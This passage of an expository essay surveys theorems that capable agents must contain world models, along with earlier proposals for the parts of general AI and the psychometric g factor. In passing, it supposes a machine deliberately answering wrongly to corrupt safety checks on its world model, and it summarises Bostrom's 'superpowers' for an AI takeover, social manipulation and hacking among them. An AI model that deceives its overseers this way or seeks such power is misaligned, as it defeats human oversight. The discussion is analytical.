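To get a general bound, let N be the number of pushes and k* the value at which the robot switches. Its failure rate guarantees that the door has a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of opening k* times or more, and the same for k* times or fewer. So k* can't be far from the average number of openings, NP. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity lands far from its average,

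|k* − NP| ≤ √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)).

We divide by N to get the error of our estimate, P̂ = k*/N. Each push involves two sub-goals (push the door, then get the required result) and the arm signal adds one more, so n = 2N + 1. Substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is √(0.5/90) ≈ 0.075, so our estimate must lie between about 0.425 and 0.575. Other values show what the bound depends on:

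| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 901 | 0.9 | 0.075 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.0047 |

Richens and colleagues point out that, for any fixed failure rate below 1, deep enough goals make the error as small as we like. But small mistakes usually add up over a long task, so the failure rate may not stay fixed. Suppose an agent keeps only 99 per cent of the best possible chance at each sub-goal, so that 1 − δ shrinks as 0.99ⁿ. For P = 0.5, the bound on the error then stays above about 0.12 at any goal depth.

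The last row of the table shows that the agent can ignore rare events. If the door has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling off its hinges, the possible error is almost five times that probability. If we asked a perfect robot about fifty pushes, it would give exactly the same answers as if the door could never fall off.

The recovered model also leaves out some knowledge of causes. Suppose each state records whether there is fire and whether there is smoke. The agent may know exactly how often the two occur together after each action without knowing which causes which. It would need to know this if somebody installed a fan that removed the smoke. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one and conclude that adapting to changes in the environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

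Agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model. If a goal has to come true straight after the agent's first action, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to achieve it, not how likely. When two buttons are equally likely to switch on a lamp, pressing either is optimal, whether they work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that in this case we can't infer any limits on the probabilities from even a perfect agent's choices.

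### Agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on agents that the theorem doesn't cover. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals. Their worst failure rate was therefore 1, and at that rate the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing.

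The method still worked fairly well. When Richens and colleagues set the depth to 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Raising the depth to 600 reduced these errors only slightly, to 0.155 and 0.031.

Deeper goals probably helped so little because the remaining errors were already in the agents' own world models. According to an appendix, the agents planned with an explicit world model built from their experience, although the recovery method used only their choices. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action an average of 100 times. If it estimates a probability of 0.2 from 100 attempts, it will typically be wrong by about 0.03, which is close to the error that remained.

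The experiment shows that we can recover a world model from the choices of an agent that has one, even if the agent is unreliable. It did not include the more controversial cases, which are agents that learn to act without building an explicit model. The theorem covers these agents too if they are capable enough.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that tosses a coin to answer every either-or question will succeed half the time. Since nobody can succeed more than all of the time, its failure rate is at most 0.5, yet its answers tell us nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5 and proves that the error is at most

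√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.5, fifty pushes and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that never randomises. Cifuentes considers the difference natural, because an agent that randomises can avoid learning exactly which option is better.

The other assumption is that the agent can see which state it is in. Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds without this assumption, even if every state looks identical. For example, a blindfolded robot that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as we like, so it can achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has done so. The only hard part is choosing which arm of the goal to pursue at the start, and for that the robot needs to know how likely the door is to open.

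This depends on how we phrase the goals. If they refer only to what the robot observes, and everything looks the same to it, it can be optimal without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if we penalised the agent for taking too long, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

Cifuentes's other improvement makes the goals much simpler. Richens and colleagues build a goal such as "at most 25 openings in 50 pushes" out of every acceptable sequence of results, of which there are more than 500 trillion. Cifuentes needs goals with only two sequences. For example, we can ask the robot to choose between one opening and three failures in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.3, three failures have a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, so the robot should choose the failures. Four failures have a probability of 0.240, so it should then prefer the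 single opening. From these two choices alone, we can work out that the probability of the door opening is between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer sequences, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

### Memory and other parts

An agent that always fails at one goal has a worst-case failure rate of 1, so *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only a low average failure rate across a family of tasks. The agent can make random choices and may not see everything relevant.

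Nayebi treats each task as a bet on whether something will happen. If the event has a probability of 0.8, an agent that always bets against it succeeds 20 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent. That is a shortfall of three quarters, so its failure rate is 0.75. An agent with a failure rate of 0.03 on this bet must bet the wrong way 4 per cent of the time (0.03/0.75). But if the event has a probability of 0.51, an agent that always bets the wrong way has a failure rate of only 0.04. We can therefore infer something about an agent from its low failure rate only if enough of the bets have one outcome that is clearly more likely.

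Nayebi uses this to prove that some tasks require memory. Imagine two corridors that end at identical doors. The red corridor's door opens 80 per cent of the time, and the blue corridor's door 20 per cent. If the robot's memory is in the same state at both doors, it has to bet the same way at both, and its average failure rate on these bets will be at least 0.375. A robot with a lower failure rate must remember something that distinguishes the corridors.

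An agent should bet on an event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so its bets alone don't reveal exactly what it expects. To find the actual number, Nayebi also offers the agent lotteries with known odds. If it prefers betting on the door to a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of winning, but not to one with an 80 per cent chance, its choices place the probability between 0.7 and 0.8.

Even a perfect model of this kind isn't enough to answer some questions about what would have happened after a different action. Suppose a drug and a placebo each cure half of all patients. The drug might cure the same patients as the placebo would, or exactly those whom the placebo would not. An agent can know both cure rates without knowing whether a patient who recovered on the drug would have recovered on the placebo. Nayebi proves that the probabilities of what happens after each action don't determine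 the answers to such questions in general.

Nayebi derives further conclusions from particular families of tasks, including "informational modularity". Suppose some bets depend on whether it is raining and others on whether a road is blocked. If both kinds are common enough, an agent with a low average failure rate must remember both facts. But it might store them as one number from 1 to 4, with 1 for dry and clear, 2 for wet and blocked, 3 for dry and blocked, and 4 for wet and clear. This preserves both facts, but the agent has no separate part for the weather that we could inspect or remove. Nayebi's modularity is therefore weaker than the separation in Herbert Simon's nearly decomposable systems, where parts interact only weakly.

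Another family of tasks involves hidden regimes, which are background conditions that change the right answer to the same question. A poker player might face cautious opponents one evening and reckless ones the next. The same raise calls for a different response each evening, so a player who does well on both must somehow keep track of which kind of opponents they are facing. Nayebi compares variables that track regimes to emotions, since an emotion can also affect many decisions at once, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything.

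The comparison implies more than the proof establishes, which is that the player's memory must differ between the two evenings. The memory needn't contain one variable that influences every decision. A complete record of every hand would also be enough, if the player worked out the mood from it each time. An agent that keeps its whole history satisfies all of Nayebi's requirements for memory, because it never confuses two different pasts.

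Nayebi does rule this out in one result, by assuming that agents remember only what the tasks require. Any two such agents with failure rates close to zero on the same tasks must draw the same distinctions in memory, though they may label them differently. This is a strong assumption, since people remember many things that never help them with any task, and a machine with ample storage has little need to discard information.

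### Information without a separate part

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't be trained to succeed at a wide range of long tasks without learning a world model. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. Their theorem is a good reason to think that a capable agent must have the information in a world model, but it doesn't refute Brooks's claim about explicit representations.

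Suppose we put the robot's answers about the door in a table, with the right arm for k from 0 to 6 and the left arm for k from 7 to 10. Anyone can recover the probability from this table by finding where the answers change. The table contains a world model, since we can use it to predict what the door will do, but no part of the table makes predictions or compares plans. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

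A table with answers for every goal would be impossibly large, so a real agent has to store the information more efficiently, but that doesn't require a separate part. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how a single system can learn to predict actions and observations together. It serves as a policy when used to predict the next action, and as a world model when used to predict what will happen after a given action. Removing the world model from such a system might also remove its ability to act. Researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out how it stores the information.

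One could also object that the theorem assumes much of what it proves. To say whether a door will open more than 25 times in 50 pushes, the robot more or less has to know how likely the door is to open. If we assume it answers such questions well, it's hardly surprising that we can extract the probability. We learn much less from everyday goals. If the maintenance robot goes to find an engineer, we can infer only that it probably has a better chance that way than by attempting the repair.

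Richens and colleagues can reasonably reply that many theories in psychology and neuroscience assume that agents have world models, whereas their own work assumes a level of competence, which we can measure. Cifuentes's simpler goals strengthen their case, because an agent doesn't have to be good at anything very elaborate for its choices to reveal the probabilities. But as the objection shows, we can conclude that the robot knows about the door only because we assumed it was good at tasks that depend on the door. Nayebi makes the same point more generally, that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction its tasks never test.

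The theorems also concern what an agent already knows, not how well it can learn. The robot has to raise an arm before it has pushed the door. A brilliant robot that had never seen this door could easily choose the wrong arm, although it could learn the right one after a few minutes of pushing. Its failure rate would be high in every unfamiliar building, so the theorem would imply nothing about it.

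### What we can specify about a superintelligence

These theorems imply that if a superintelligence reliably succeeds at tasks where the right choice depends on some fact, and it can't look that fact up when needed, it must carry information about it. This holds whether the superintelligence is a neural network, a network of computers or something nobody has thought of yet. For example, a machine that plans successful voyages months ahead must have information about how ships, weather and ports behave.

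But the usual definitions of superintelligence don't imply that the theorems' conditions hold. They require a machine to greatly outperform people, while the failure rate compares an agent with the best possible agent. Suppose the best possible agent would succeed at some project 90 per cent of the time, the best human team 0.1 per cent and a new machine 5 per cent. The machine would succeed fifty times as often as the humans, but its failure rate would be about 0.94. For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error in the recovered probability could then be as large as 0.30.

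The real world also breaks some of the proof's assumptions. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can always return to any earlier state, but some changes, such as the burning of a library or the extinction of a species, can't be undone. They also assume that the probabilities of an action's outcomes never change, but people change their behavior once they learn what a machine is doing, and markets change with them. The proof therefore doesn't establish how accurate a superintelligence's world model would have to be, though these problems don't show that it could do without one.

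We also can't use the theorems to write a complete list of what a superintelligence must contain. We can derive a required distinction only from a task we have described, and "virtually all domains of interest" doesn't describe specific tasks. If all our examples involve navigating by day, we can't conclude that the machine must know the stars. We can keep adding tasks, but a superintelligence might rely on distinctions that people have never drawn, and we couldn't write a task to test for those.

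Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents to help check whether their plans are safe. Their method needs only the agent's choices, so it could still be useful if the agent had no separate world model for us to find. But it would be hard to apply to larger environments. Their small one already has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to recover, and a world that we describe with just 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. The method also relies on the agent trying to achieve the goals we give it. If a machine deliberately raised the wrong arm, we would recover the wrong probability, and we might not be able to tell from its answers about that door.

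## Earlier lists of required parts and how they fared

The theorems let us derive only what a stated task requires. But people have often listed the parts of an advanced AI without a proof, and we can now compare some of those lists with existing machines.

Someone who claims that an intelligent machine needs grammar, for example, may mean that programmers have to write the rules of grammar into it, or only that it has to produce grammatical sentences. Language models write grammatical English although nobody programmed the rules into them, which refutes the first claim but is consistent with the second.

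### A mind in five layers

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, proposed a design with five layers, each resting on the one below. In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, he announced it as his institute's attempt at a general theory of intelligence. The layers are:

- **Code:** the programs and data structures that programmers write directly, which correspond to neurons in a brain.
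- **Sensory modalities:** systems such as vision, which process raw input and can also produce mental images.
- **Concepts:** reusable patterns learned from experience, such as "red" or "light bulb".
- **Thoughts:** temporary combinations of concepts, such as the meaning of a sentence.
- **Deliberation:** sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design.

These are mostly claims about mechanisms. When Yudkowsky tried to imagine a triangular light bulb, he pictured a glass pyramid and then rounded its edges, because sharp glass cuts people. In his theory, the concept "triangular" changes an image that the visual system supplies, so a program that stores "light bulb" only as a word linked to other words has no image to change.

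He argued that if programmers leave out a lower layer, they have to compensate by adding facts endlessly. For example, a team that didn't know how computers add might enter the answer to every sum by hand. To cover every pair of 32-bit numbers, they would need 2³² × 2³² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries, while an adding circuit needs only a few rules for combining bits. Similarly, a machine that can picture a journey doesn't need to store the fact that going from A to B and then from B to C takes you from A to C.

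Yudkowsky called the layers "necessary but not sufficient", because a machine would also need the right senses, concepts and goals. He mentioned that earlier researchers had tried and failed to build intelligence without senses. But he admitted that the same reasoning would make two legs a requirement, since they had also failed to build intelligence without those.

Nobody has built a general intelligence to this design. Yudkowsky himself criticised it in 2008, in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. A reader, Emil Gilliam, had pointed out that Yudkowsky's plan for AI closely resembled his account of the human mind, and Yudkowsky had replied that engineers couldn't build a completely alien mind because they wouldn't understand it. He later compared this reply to thinking that a flying machine needs feathers because you don't understand flight.

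Language models have since shown that the layer of sensory modalities doesn't have to be built by hand. Yudkowsky thought it was among the best candidates for programmers to code directly, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from text alone and could still answer many questions about journeys and light bulbs. His view that a machine should mostly learn concepts for itself has fared better. Some language models also now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which resembles deliberation, but this only weakly supports his theory because many other designs would also reason in steps.

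### Ingredients of human learning

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) bases its list on research into how children learn. It begins with two abilities that infants have very early, which it calls "start-up software". The first, intuitive physics, includes the expectation that objects are solid and continue to exist. The second, intuitive psychology, includes the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. This lets a child who watches an expert play a new video game work out that the character is seeking rewards, and therefore which objects are good.

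The other ingredients concern learning and speed. People build causal models of the world, combine familiar parts into new ideas, and use what they learned from earlier tasks to learn new ones faster. They also recognise patterns quickly, so they don't have to reason everything out.

Lake and colleagues write that their case for the start-up software holds whether children are born with it or learn it, and they expect that future neural networks might learn some of the ingredients. Their list is therefore not a list of things that programmers must build in. They also limit their argument to machines that learn and think as people do, so a machine that outperformed people in some very different way wouldn't refute it.

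One of their concerns was that machines needed far more experience than people. The best-known game-playing network of the time needed hundreds of hours to learn a video game that people could pick up in about two. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye and colleagues described a program that exceeded the human benchmark on the median of 26 games after two hours of play on each. It learned a model of each game and used it to search for good moves. Schwarzer and colleagues then reached roughly human-level performance with the same amount of play in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). Their program was trained to predict its own future internal states, but it chose its moves without search. Learning these games quickly therefore doesn't require search, though it may require some kind of prediction.

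Intuitive physics has been harder to learn. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) concerns networks that process images and text. Further training can make them good at a particular physical task, but they don't appear to learn intuitions that carry over to others. The paper proposes that they might learn better by building towers themselves, as children do with blocks. The networks' apparent failure to apply what they learned to other tasks is evidence that they lacked something on the list, but not that programmers have to supply it. If the proposal is right, the networks could learn it from experience.

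Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the 2016 list, later argued more directly for building such parts in. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), which he wrote with Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, proposes that engineers give machines explicit models of the world and of the people they work with. They worried that abilities which merely emerge from training for other purposes could be brittle, and they also wanted people to be able to understand their "thought partners". A doctor might prefer a program with an explicit model of the patient because its reasoning is easier to follow, even if another program makes equally good diagnoses without one. Making a program easier to understand is a good reason to build a part in, but it doesn't make the part necessary for intelligence.

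### Six modules

The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed a list of mechanisms in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts what would happen after possible actions. A cost module scores the predictions, and an actor looks for the actions with the lowest cost. The list also includes a short-term memory and a "configurator" that adjusts the other modules to the current task.

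LeCun observed that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, and suggested that this is because the teenager already has a good model of how the world works. He doubted that larger language models would be enough to reproduce this ability. His design would also be unusually easy to inspect, because engineers would know where to find the world model. Part of the cost module would stay fixed, so learning couldn't change the machine's basic drives.

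Researchers have built parts of LeCun's design. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They used its predictions to plan how robot arms should pick up and move objects in laboratories not in the training data. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company to pursue the approach. Nobody has yet shown that the whole design produces general intelligence.

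Language models without LeCun's six modules have learned to write large programs, and one of them found most of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This refutes the idea that programmers must separate prediction from action before a machine can carry out long intellectual tasks. It is weaker evidence about driving or housework, where his argument is more plausible. The theorems about world models don't settle the matter either, because they show that a system needs information about the world, not that it needs a separate module to hold it.

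### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a reason to distrust lists like these in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use more and more computation had beaten methods based on human knowledge. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat programs designed to reason like grandmasters. Something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

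The mistake is tempting because human knowledge usually helps at first. Suppose a speech recogniser based on phonetics gets 20 per cent of words wrong, and extra computing power barely improves it. A general learning program starts at 40 per cent, but its error rate falls by a quarter whenever its computing power doubles. Its error rate is 30 per cent after one doubling, 22.5 per cent after two, and about 17 per cent after three. If computing power doubles every two years, the phonetic recogniser is still more accurate than the general program after four years, but less accurate after six.

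Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated for us to write down, and that we should build in only methods that can discover this complexity. He recommended two, search and learning, so even he had a very short list of mechanisms.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity. For example, designers of many image-recognition networks built in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left, by having the network apply the same filter all over a picture. The chess computer Deep Blue, one of Sutton's examples, also used a great deal of chess knowledge to evaluate the positions it searched.

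Language models are a harder case because, although they use general learning methods and huge amounts of computation, they learn from what people have already written. Sutton himself has questioned whether they are an example of his lesson. They support the narrower claim that programmers don't have to write human knowledge into a machine by hand, but they don't show that a machine can do without that knowledge, since they learned it from our books and websites.

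### The ARC-AGI tests

Another way to argue that machines lack a required part is to design a test that they fail. François Chollet did this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In his test, later called ARC-AGI, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every closed shape". The puzzles need very little knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes, so remembering facts helps little.

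Language models did badly for years. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent, and GPT-4o about 5 per cent in 2024. Chollet thought that a successful system would probably have to search for short programs that reproduce the examples. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with much more computation. Chollet suggested that o3 might be searching for programs written in ordinary language as it reasoned. He may have been right, but the score couldn't show whether o3 worked that way. If we treat every success as proof that the system contains the supposedly missing part, no result could count against the claim that the part is needed.

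Two harder versions followed. ARC-AGI-2 has more difficult grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore to find out what the goal is. People could solve all of these games when the test launched, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), while the leading models scored below 1 per cent. Chollet and colleagues had reported a similar failure on the earlier puzzles in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The scores for November 2026 come from two articles by Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*:

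| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra); 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | No early score | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The setup is the software that connects a model to the game, and it can determine how the game looks to the model and how much of its earlier play the model can consult. The same model scored almost 30 percentage points higher with the adapted setup, so we can't treat either score as a measure of the model alone. The perfect score does show what the whole system can do. But if an engineer had added a notebook that kept track of every move, the score would show that a model with a notebook can solve the games, and the notebook would be a hand-built part.

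The standard scores show that by November the models had largely acquired whatever they lacked in March, but not that they can handle every kind of unfamiliar problem. Developers knew what the test looked like and could prepare for it, and each earlier version was followed by one that was much harder for machines.

### Lists of what a superintelligence could do

Bostrom's lists in *Superintelligence* are harder to refute because they describe performance. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually create the others.

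These are ways a system can be better than us, and we can't find them by looking inside it. They also suit different tasks. A person who thinks and acts ten times as fast can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people who search separately may be only a little faster than one.

One member of the reading group doubted that adding more minds helps much, even in science. He estimated that the number of important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists grew. He blamed poor organisation, saying that nobody can read most of what other scientists produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One member who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, had found that each experiment had to be much more complicated than the last. Millions of AI scientists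 might organise themselves better than we do, but they would still face harder problems.

Bostrom also lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI take over the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, they are intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these superpowers only if it is substantially better in that area than the rest of civilisation combined. AI systems can now do some of the work in all six areas, but none is known to have reached that level in any.

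An AI wouldn't need to start with all six. For example, a system that was excellent at AI research could give itself social skills. The list may also leave something out. Bostrom attributes human power to a slight improvement in general mental abilities, but the organiser of the reading group suggests it may have come from a better ability to pass on culture, so storing and sharing knowledge might belong on the list as a separate item. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that more intelligence always brings much more power. For example, elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't have power over them.

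Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shortens the list to the tasks a system uses to improve its own intelligence, arguing that an intelligence explosion depends only on these. For example, a machine might write poetry badly and still improve itself. He concentrates on prediction because hacking and social manipulation depend partly on predicting how computers and people will respond.

Benthall starts with Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence I,

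dI/dt = O/R,

where O is the effort that goes into improving the system and R is its resistance to improvement. If O grows in proportion to I and R stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also grows in proportion to I, intelligence grows only at a steady rate.

To estimate R for prediction, he uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after we observe data D:

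P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

A system can improve its predictions by calculating the probability of a hypothesis given the data more accurately or faster, starting with a better prior probability P(H), or getting better data. But accuracy has a maximum, and hardware limits speed. Benthall thinks a system can't intelligently improve its prior, because the prior is by definition what it believes before it has any data. Better data have to come from the world. He concludes that a system won't get very far by rewriting its own software, and that we should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

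Benthall is right that we can worry about self-improvement without expecting a machine to be good at everything. But a limit on improvement may be far off. For example, replacing bubble sort with quicksort makes sorting a long list much faster on the same computer. A system could also use its experience to choose a better prior for its successor, just as a doctor who has worked in fifty hospitals knows what to expect in the next one. Benthall could call this a use of data, but the successor would still learn faster. A capable system might also obtain more hardware and data for itself. Benthall accepts that the result would then depend on the system's surroundings, so his argument doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

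### Many services or one general method

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether there would be a single mind to divide into parts. He expected superintelligent abilities to come from many AI services, including translation, design and the development of new services. Agents would be one kind of product among others.

Drexler described the services by what they do and left their implementation open. But he also argued that engineers can best achieve broad abilities by combining components that each focus on a particular task. If he was right, we could easily list the main components of such a system, because engineers would have chosen and assembled them.

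This prediction has had mixed results. A single language model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions, although nobody built a separate component for each task. Drexler allowed for broad services as well as narrow ones, so this counts more against his preference for focused components than against his overall account. He also argued that generally intelligent agents would offer no compelling value, yet companies now sell general models that work as agents for hours at a time. As he expected, however, these products often combine a model with search engines and other programs, and AI systems do some of the work of developing AI.

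*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* asks the related question of whether general intelligence is compact or an ensemble. If it is compact, one method can solve most real-world problems efficiently without being a collection of narrower methods. If it is an ensemble, a general mind selects, combines or creates specialised methods for different problems. The answer affects how quickly AI could improve, because a better compact method would help with everything at once, while a better way of predicting the weather might not improve an ensemble's predictions about elections.

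The human brain is the best evidence for the ensemble view. Damage to one region can leave adults unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition impairs recognition of objects but not faces. Face recognition itself becomes more specialised during infancy. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. Adults also develop specialised skills when they practise chess or the piano, and becoming a good pianist doesn't usually make someone a good chess player.

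Some people also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. Suppose a program has to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For every sequence that continues with a 0, there is an otherwise identical one that continues with a 1. Averaged over all sequences, every program is therefore right half the time. But we don't face every possible problem equally often. The real world has patterns, and a method that exploits common patterns can be useful in many fields.

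The post suggests that the more structure the world has, the more compact general intelligence is likely to be. One reader gave the counterexample of a search for the highest point on a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow towers. The landscape has plenty of structure, but the searcher has to find each tower separately.

Supporters of the compact view can point out that brain tissue is flexible. In people born blind, the area that normally handles vision can help them read Braille or understand speech. Supporters can also point to language models, whose core and training procedure fit in a few hundred lines of code. Much the same procedure works for poetry, law and programming.

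But GPT-3 contains 175 billion learned numbers, which might include thousands of specialised methods. So a compact learning procedure may produce an ensemble of methods. The same reader proposed a category for this, a "universally adaptable" mind that creates special methods as it needs them. He thought the more important contrast was between this kind of mind and one that can't go far beyond a fixed set of methods. The post's author replied that a better learning procedure would help a universally adaptable mind learn new subjects faster, but wouldn't automatically improve the skills it already had.

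This middle position fits both people and language models better than either extreme. If a superintelligence is also like this, its designers could describe how it learns before they build it, but they would find it much harder to list the specialised methods it will end up with, because those depend on what it learns.

### Which lists people remember

The lists in this section are too small and unusual a sample to show how often such lists succeed. If a hundred researchers each named a part that machines will need, and forty were right, engineers would soon take those forty parts for granted while critics kept quoting the sixty mistakes. Someone who knew only the quotations would wrongly conclude that such predictions always fail.

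Alan Turing's 1950 proposal is one list that succeeded, though people seldom count it as a list. Lake and colleagues recall that he thought building and educating a "child-machine" would be easier than reproducing an adult mind. He pictured the child's mind as a notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets, which describes an untrained neural network fairly well.

Sutton's examples have a similar problem. He chose fields where general methods had already won and left out those where people still rely on hand-built parts. Pocket calculators use arithmetic procedures that people designed, and the program that checked the proof of the four color theorem follows rules of logic that people wrote.

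The lists by Yudkowsky, Lake and colleagues, and LeCun all draw on the human mind. If machines turn out not to need some human feature, all three lists could be wrong for the same reason, so they shouldn't count as three independent failures. A fairer test would be to trace what happened to every design in a book like *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), which included Yudkowsky's five layers. Even then, many designs would be impossible to score because nobody built them.

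## Lists of human abilities used as a specification for machines

Yudkowsky, Lake and LeCun chose the items on their lists themselves. Psychologists have obtained a list of human abilities more systematically, by giving people many different tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. Some AI researchers now use this list to specify what a machine needs to be generally intelligent. But the list describes how people differ from one another, which may be a poor guide to how machines differ from people.

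### From test scores to a list

At the start of the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject usually did well in others. He suggested that every score has three ingredients:

score = a × g + s + error

Here g is a general ability that the pupil uses in every subject, a (the "loading") is how strongly the subject depends on g, and s is an ability that matters only in that subject. If he was right, scores in different subjects correlate only because of g, and the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings. For example, if the loadings are 0.8 for English and 0.7 for mathematics, the correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Among pupils with the same g, English scores would not help predict mathematics scores.

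The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that this roughly held in Spearman's own data but failed in larger and more varied collections of tests. Two vocabulary tests, for example, usually correlate more strongly than their loadings on g imply, because both depend on knowing words.

Psychologists responded by adding more factors. They grouped tests that correlate especially strongly, treated each group as a factor, and then analysed the correlations between the factors until only one remained at the top. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory has three levels, with the general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow abilities such as induction (working out a rule from examples) at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis, and that almost all major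 intelligence tests that examiners give to one person at a time now follow it to some extent.

The blogger Dalliard describes one such analysis in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to Shalizi. The 29 parts of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson test all correlate positively with one another, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.73. John Carroll, the last C in CHC, found that g and nine narrower factors fitted these scores well. The loadings on g ranged from 0.28 for recognising incomplete pictures to 0.78 for solving practical mathematics problems.

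In this analysis g accounted for 59 per cent of the variance that the tests had in common, more than the other nine factors together. Its share of the total variance is smaller, because scores also depend on something specific to each test and on chance. Dalliard puts this share at generally less than half, and Shalizi at between a quarter and two-thirds, usually around a third.

### A general factor without a general ability

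When all the tests in a set correlate positively, factor analysis always produces a general factor. Shalizi and Dalliard agree on this but disagree about how much it matters.

Shalizi gives his students a similar exercise with cars. He reduces ten measurements, including weight, price, horsepower and fuel economy, to two factors that together describe 83 per cent of the variance. The larger factor is roughly the car's size. It is a useful summary, but no single part of the car corresponds to it.

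In the 1910s, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if there is no general ability at all. Suppose people have 1,000 separate mental abilities, which all vary by the same amount and don't correlate with each other. We write ten tests that each use a random 500 of these abilities, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the 500. On average, any two tests share 250 abilities, so their correlation is about

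250/500 = 0.5.

The overlap varies slightly from pair to pair, but nearly all of the 45 correlations will be between 0.47 and 0.53. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variance. When all the correlations are equal, it weights every test equally, and for ten tests its share of the variance is

(1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55 per cent.

A factor analysis that left out the variance unique to each test would give 50 per cent. Either figure is higher than g usually explains in real tests. Yet on average only about one of the thousand abilities appears in all ten tests (1,000/2¹⁰ ≈ 1), and it accounts for a five-hundredth of the variance in each.

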